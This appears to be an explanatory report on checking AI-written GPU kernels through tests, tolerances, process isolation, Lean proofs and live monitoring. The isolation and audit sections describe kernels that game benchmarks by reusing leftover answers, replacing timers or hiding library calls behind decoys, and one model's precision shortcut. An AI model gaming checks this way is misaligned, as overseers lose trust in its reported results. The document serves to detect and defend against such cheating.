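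Shared software can spread one fault to many systems. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton kernels, so a mistake in Triton can reach developers who have never written a kernel. Triton can also inherit bugs from LLVM, the toolkit underneath it, and its 3.7.1 release fixed one. In the worst case, a faulty kernel would cause an AI system and a second model monitoring it to fail together. None of the accounts here describes such a case. Sharing also lets more users notice a fault and everyone install the same fix. A faulty AI-written kernel that one company uses privately would do less widespread damage, but outsiders couldn't find its mistakes.

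Faults may also become harder to find as fewer people understand the code. The FlashAttention failure took more than two years to explain, even though the code was public and specialists had written it. AI systems now change production code that is less open to inspection. *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model rewrote the kernels that serve it. But agents can also help engineers investigate faults, so repairs won't necessarily be slower when fewer people understand the code.

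When the same agent writes a kernel and its tests, an error about what the kernel should compute can appear in both, so the incorrect kernel can pass. Vu and Tan found existing tests that shared the faulty logic of the kernels they were meant to check.

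## How can fast code be checked?

Engineers have to combine several checks on a fast kernel and keep monitoring it after release, because no single check is enough. Tests on varied inputs are easy to run and catch many mistakes, but they can miss races between threads and bugs on inputs that nobody thought to try. A proof covers every input, but most proofs assume exact arithmetic, and few proof tools support the newest chips' instructions.

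### Testing with awkward inputs

An ordinary kernel test uses a few random inputs of one size, so the easiest improvement is to vary the sizes. Sarkar tested this on 24 kernels, of which 15 were correct and nine contained planted mistakes, such as a missing square root. For each kernel and number format, a program generated 30 inputs, including awkward sizes such as 3 and 1,025. It compared each output with a reference calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, whose rounding errors are far smaller than the kernel's. The tests caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. They also made no errors on a slightly larger set, run on five types of GPU.

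Most of the planted mistakes distort nearly every result, but some appear only at certain sizes. Sarkar reports that without the awkward sizes, the tests caught none of the size-dependent mistakes.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how many of a model's own mistakes such tests would catch. The planted mistakes follow patterns other researchers have documented in AI-written kernels, but some look too easy to catch. One kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 in GELU and so returns twice the right answer. It passed the ordinary test in Sarkar's experiment but would fail at KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001.

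Models make mistakes that depend on array size. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from array sizes recorded while serving real models. Of 32 errors in kernels by 2025 models, 30 were failures to compile. The other two produced wrong numbers, mainly because of faulty padding on large inputs. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on production operations. On average, their kernels passed at 22% of array sizes for the hardest operation, an 8-bit mixture-of-experts kernel, and at every size for the nine easiest.

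Stronger models may be more likely to take shortcuts with precision. In Amazon's search, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a kernel that was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline and passed NVIDIA's tests. The kernel multiplied in FP16, and its rounding error grew with the length of the sums, so it failed at some sizes the benchmark didn't include. A corrected version was only 4.17 times as fast as the baseline, but Qu and colleagues report that later kernels built on it reached 15.20 times the baseline speed.

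### Deciding how much error to allow

KernelBench uses one tolerance for every 32-bit task, so a table of zeros can pass as a softmax. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each input. It runs the reference code in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measures the difference between the results, and allows a new kernel an error of roughly four times that difference. For a softmax whose largest output is 0.000004, this would cut the allowed error from 0.0001 to about 0.00000001, and a table of zeros would fail.

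Li and colleagues combined this test with checks for cheating and used them to audit six existing test programs on 716 kernels. Among the kernels that each program accepted and the audit could judge, 52–67% failed the audit. These rates overstate the problem for ordinary kernels because the sample included some that the researchers had built as test cases. The audit also rejected kernels that called a forbidden library or hid work from the timer, so a failure didn't always mean a wrong answer. The six programs also wrongly rejected 5–12% of the kernels that passed the audit.

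Stricter checks leave fewer kernels to use. When Li and colleagues used the audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved one for 62 of them (26.7%). Independent reviewers examined 61 of these kernels and found 60 clean and one unsafe. The six existing programs approved a kernel for 40.1–90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1–40.5% of the chosen kernels were unsafe.

Kernels in 8-bit formats need looser rules, because even correct ones can differ noticeably from the reference on a few outputs. FlashInfer-Bench accepts such a kernel if a set share of its outputs, for example 95%, is within the tolerance. If the output has 4,096 columns, a kernel that got the last 128 badly wrong would pass, because they make up only 3% of the output.

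A kernel that picks the next token at random needs a different test. Xing and colleagues run the kernel many times and compare how often each token appears with how often it should. Their measure is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. It would be about 0.82 in the earlier example, where a faulty top-k step dropped the most likely of three tokens. Such a test could have caught the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025, but only with inputs that triggered the fault.

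Running a kernel several times on the same input can expose a race or a read of uninitialised memory, because the output may change from run to run. But a race doesn't always change the output. *LARK* gives the example of a matrix-product kernel that is missing one barrier (an instruction that makes threads wait for each other). Without it, a thread could overwrite a tile that another thread is still reading. On a given GPU the reads may always finish first, so the kernel can pass every test. A correct kernel's output can also vary between runs, since adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

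Tools that directly monitor memory accesses can find some of these faults. Amazon's team ran such a tool on each kernel it planned to submit, but with only one small input.

### Keeping the kernel away from the test

Better inputs don't help if the kernel can interfere with the test. FlashInfer-Bench has a mode that runs each kernel in its own process, then shuts down the process and clears its state on the GPU. This prevents a kernel from finding the right answer in memory left over from an earlier run. A lock also reserves the GPU during timing so other jobs don't affect the measurement.

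Starting a new process for every kernel takes time, so by default the benchmark reuses one process per GPU. It moves a kernel to the isolated mode after repeated failures. A kernel that cheats successfully doesn't fail, so the default offers less protection against cheating than full isolation.

Running a kernel in a separate process doesn't protect the timer if the timer runs in that process too. Li and colleagues record which timing functions are in place before they load a kernel, so they can tell if it replaces one. To detect copied work, they also replace the result of a suspicious library call with random noise. If the kernel's answer changes, the kernel was relying on the library. This test works even if the code also contains a decoy kernel that runs but has no effect.

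### Proving that a kernel is correct

Proving a kernel equivalent to its reference means showing that, for every allowed input, it finishes without a fault and gives the same answer. *LARK*, which describes a proof tool of the same name, also requires this to hold whatever the GPU's memory contained beforehand, which rules out kernels whose answers depend on leftover values.

LARK uses agents to write the proofs and Lean to check them, and Lean rejects any proof that contains a mistake. The first step is to prove that between two barriers, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. The rest of the proof can then treat the threads as if they ran one after another, instead of considering every possible order. An agent then reorganises the kernel's many small steps into a shorter program with loops and proves that it behaves identically. Finally, agents prove that this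 program gives the same answer as the PyTorch reference.

With Opus 5.5, LARK proved all five fused kernels in one benchmark correct. It also verified nine of ten kernels from open-source projects such as vLLM and SGLang, after the researchers had adapted them slightly. The tenth was the llm.c softmax with the harmless race. The researchers also changed one detail, such as a plus sign or a loop limit, in kernels that LARK had verified. LARK rejected all 42 altered versions.

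Other projects have had agents write verified kernels. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, present verified kernels for all 100 KernelBench Level 1 tasks, written almost entirely by coding agents in a framework called Kuiper. They call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for this work because KernelBench's tests accept some wrong kernels and reject some correct ones.

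### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

LARK, like Volta, treats numbers as exact. Subtracting the largest score first makes no difference to a softmax in exact arithmetic, so both tools could accept an FP16 softmax that overflows because it skips this step. They could also accept the FlashAttention kernel whose rounding made GPT-2's training collapse.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) presents a system that instead proves that a kernel matches its reference in 32-bit arithmetic, including the rounding. The system caught a softmax kernel that ignored NaN, a marker for an invalid number, when the reference would have passed it on. Ignoring a NaN can hide an earlier fault. The system treats functions such as the exponential as black boxes, so a proof holds only if the kernel and the reference use the same version of each function. The proof failed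 when a model substituted a faster, less accurate exponential.

Claude Opus 5 wrote kernels that the system proved equivalent on all 30 KernelBench tasks tested. The kernels for 22 of those tasks also passed a separate tool's checks for memory and thread safety. The equivalence proofs rely on the system accurately translating each parallel kernel into a sequential program.

Requiring identical rounding excludes many good kernels. For a matrix product, the order of additions is part of the specification, so a kernel that adds in a different order fails even if it is just as accurate. Browne and colleagues say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels. The table shows how each approach would treat three kernels:

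| Kernel | Ordinary random tests | Proof with exact numbers | Proof with 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstanceNorm that adds ε where it should subtract it to recover the variance | Can pass | Fails | Fails |
| Softmax that doesn't subtract the largest score | Passes if scores are small | Passes | Fails |
| Correct matrix product that adds in a different order | Passes | Passes | Fails |

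The most useful proof would show that a kernel's output always stays within a stated distance of the reference output. LARK doesn't prove such a limit, so its developers test for rounding errors separately on a GPU. This combination is sensible for now, because the proof rules out mathematical mistakes and the tests only have to check for numerical ones.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a kernel depends on assumptions, including that the prover's version of the kernel matches the real code. *ProofWright* (2025) describes an early system for proving the safety and equivalence of AI-written CUDA kernels. According to Browne and colleagues, it relied on a language model to translate each kernel for the prover, so a bad translation could produce a valid proof about the wrong program. Their system and LARK use fixed translation programs, which people can inspect once and reuse.

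The reference also needs a precise meaning. *TorchLean* (2026) provides one in Lean for PyTorch-style models, and Browne and colleagues build on it, but *TorchLean* doesn't verify the CUDA kernels that run those models. LARK assumes unlimited GPU memory, so it can't detect a write outside the space a program has reserved.

These tools often can't check the fastest kernels. On Blackwell chips, a kernel can start copying data or multiplying tiles and do other work while that runs. Qu and colleagues looked for formal tools before their search and found none that could model these asynchronous instructions. The best candidate covered about 16% of their problems. LARK doesn't support asynchronous operations either. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models some of them and proves the correctness of simple versions of a matrix product, FlashAttention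 and a three-kernel mixture-of-experts calculation.

TVM's developers hope that defining their IR in Lean will let many projects share this work. But a proof about code in an IR doesn't cover the code's later translation into the chip's instructions. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes an attempt to extend proofs to that translation for Amazon's Trainium chip. The project generates Lean definitions for hundreds of instructions from the hardware team's specification. Its long-term goal is a compiler that proves each step of the translation correct.

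### Releasing and monitoring a kernel

Because tests and proofs can both miss faults, operators need to be able to remove a kernel quickly. FlashInfer-Bench includes a tool that swaps kernels into SGLang or vLLM without changes to the server's code. Before the server starts, the tool lists the fastest kernel for each array size among those that stayed within the error limit. It then uses this list to choose the kernel for each call. Operators can return to the original kernels by switching the tool off.

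Xing and colleagues found that the lookup slowed complete requests by less than 0.8%. They also swapped in two AI-written versions of a normalisation kernel, but both were slower than the original when handling 64 requests at once. The experiment therefore shows that kernels can be swapped live, but not that doing so saves time.

The tool chooses kernels from earlier test results, so it can't detect one that starts giving wrong answers on live requests. An operator could catch this by first sending a small share of traffic to the new kernel and comparing the quality of the answers with the old version's. If the old version answers 80% of test questions correctly, detecting a five-point drop with 80% reliability takes about 1,000 answers from each version, and detecting a one-point drop takes about 25,000.

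Comparing the kernels' outputs directly would be more sensitive. A server could also run the old kernel on one call in 1,000 and compare the two results. If the new kernel is twice as fast, this adds only 0.2% to its running time. The comparison would detect a fault that affects one call in 10,000 about once every 10 million calls. A kernel that runs 50 times a second in each of a model's 60 layers makes that many calls in under an hour.

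### Can reviewers keep up?

Amazon's team required a person to approve every kernel before submitting it to NVIDIA's site. That person could not realistically read all the code, because the kernels had a median of about 7,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a kernel of that length would take 23 hours to read, and 235 of them would take one reviewer about three years. The approval therefore depended mostly on automatic checks, which could be faulty. For a time, the team's scoring program counted some incomplete tests as passes.

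Other software teams have the same problem. Coding agents can produce thousands of proposed changes a week, and human review struggles to keep pace, according to notes by AI Engineer (2026) on a talk by Varun Pant of Amazon Web Services. The notes also describe how the developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, run about 100 million random tests a night to compare its production code with a simpler model written in Lean. People can then concentrate on reviewing the simpler model.

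LARK reduces reviewers' work in a similar way. People check its description of the GPU and the meaning of the PyTorch reference before agents write any kernels, so they don't have to read each kernel afterwards. Reviewers could then keep up with thousands of kernels, provided LARK supports the instructions those kernels use.

### Is checking getting cheaper as fast as writing?

Amazon's search suggests that measuring kernels already limits progress more than writing them does. Early in the run, agents queued for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent reserved a GPU even while its code compiled on a CPU and a command shell took 12–15 seconds to start. After engineers moved the compiling elsewhere and made several other changes, agents measured 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs.

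Qu and colleagues conclude that the supply of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, appears to limit the search, although they haven't tested this by varying the number of agents. Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. A controlling agent beat a fixed search procedure on 35 of 38 problems in equal time, mainly because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, though its choices were no better per attempt.

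Engineers can remove wasted time around a measurement, but each timed run still needs a GPU to itself. Thorough tests, on extra sizes and extreme values, at first took an estimated quarter of the time that agents had GPUs reserved. The team then ran them mainly on kernels that set a new record for their problem. Only about one kernel in 40 got the extra tests, including 95% of the record-setters. This is a good way to save GPU time because a search discards most of the kernels it produces.

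Proofs cost more. Opus 5.5 used an average of 107 million input tokens to prove each of LARK's five fused kernels correct. At 50 cents per million, that would be about $54 per kernel, while Costa and colleagues spent $5–12 to find a fast convolution or matrix product. Stronger models can lower the cost. For one kernel, Opus 5.5 needed 15.5 million input tokens, while the weaker GLM 5.3 needed 71.9 million. But longer programs tend to cost more to prove correct, and Amazon's kernels are far longer than the 300-line example in *LARK*.

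A $54 proof is still a trivial expense for a heavily used kernel. The 10,000-GPU cluster that could recover the cost of a $12 search in under three minutes would recover the cost of the proof in about 11 minutes.

The larger obstacle is that no existing tool can produce a proof for many of the fastest kernels. Agents can start using a new instruction as soon as they have its documentation and a chip to test it on, but a prover can't handle it until someone has defined exactly what it does. Checking is therefore likely to lag furthest behind on new hardware, where experts have had little time to optimise kernels and AI-written code can bring the largest gains.
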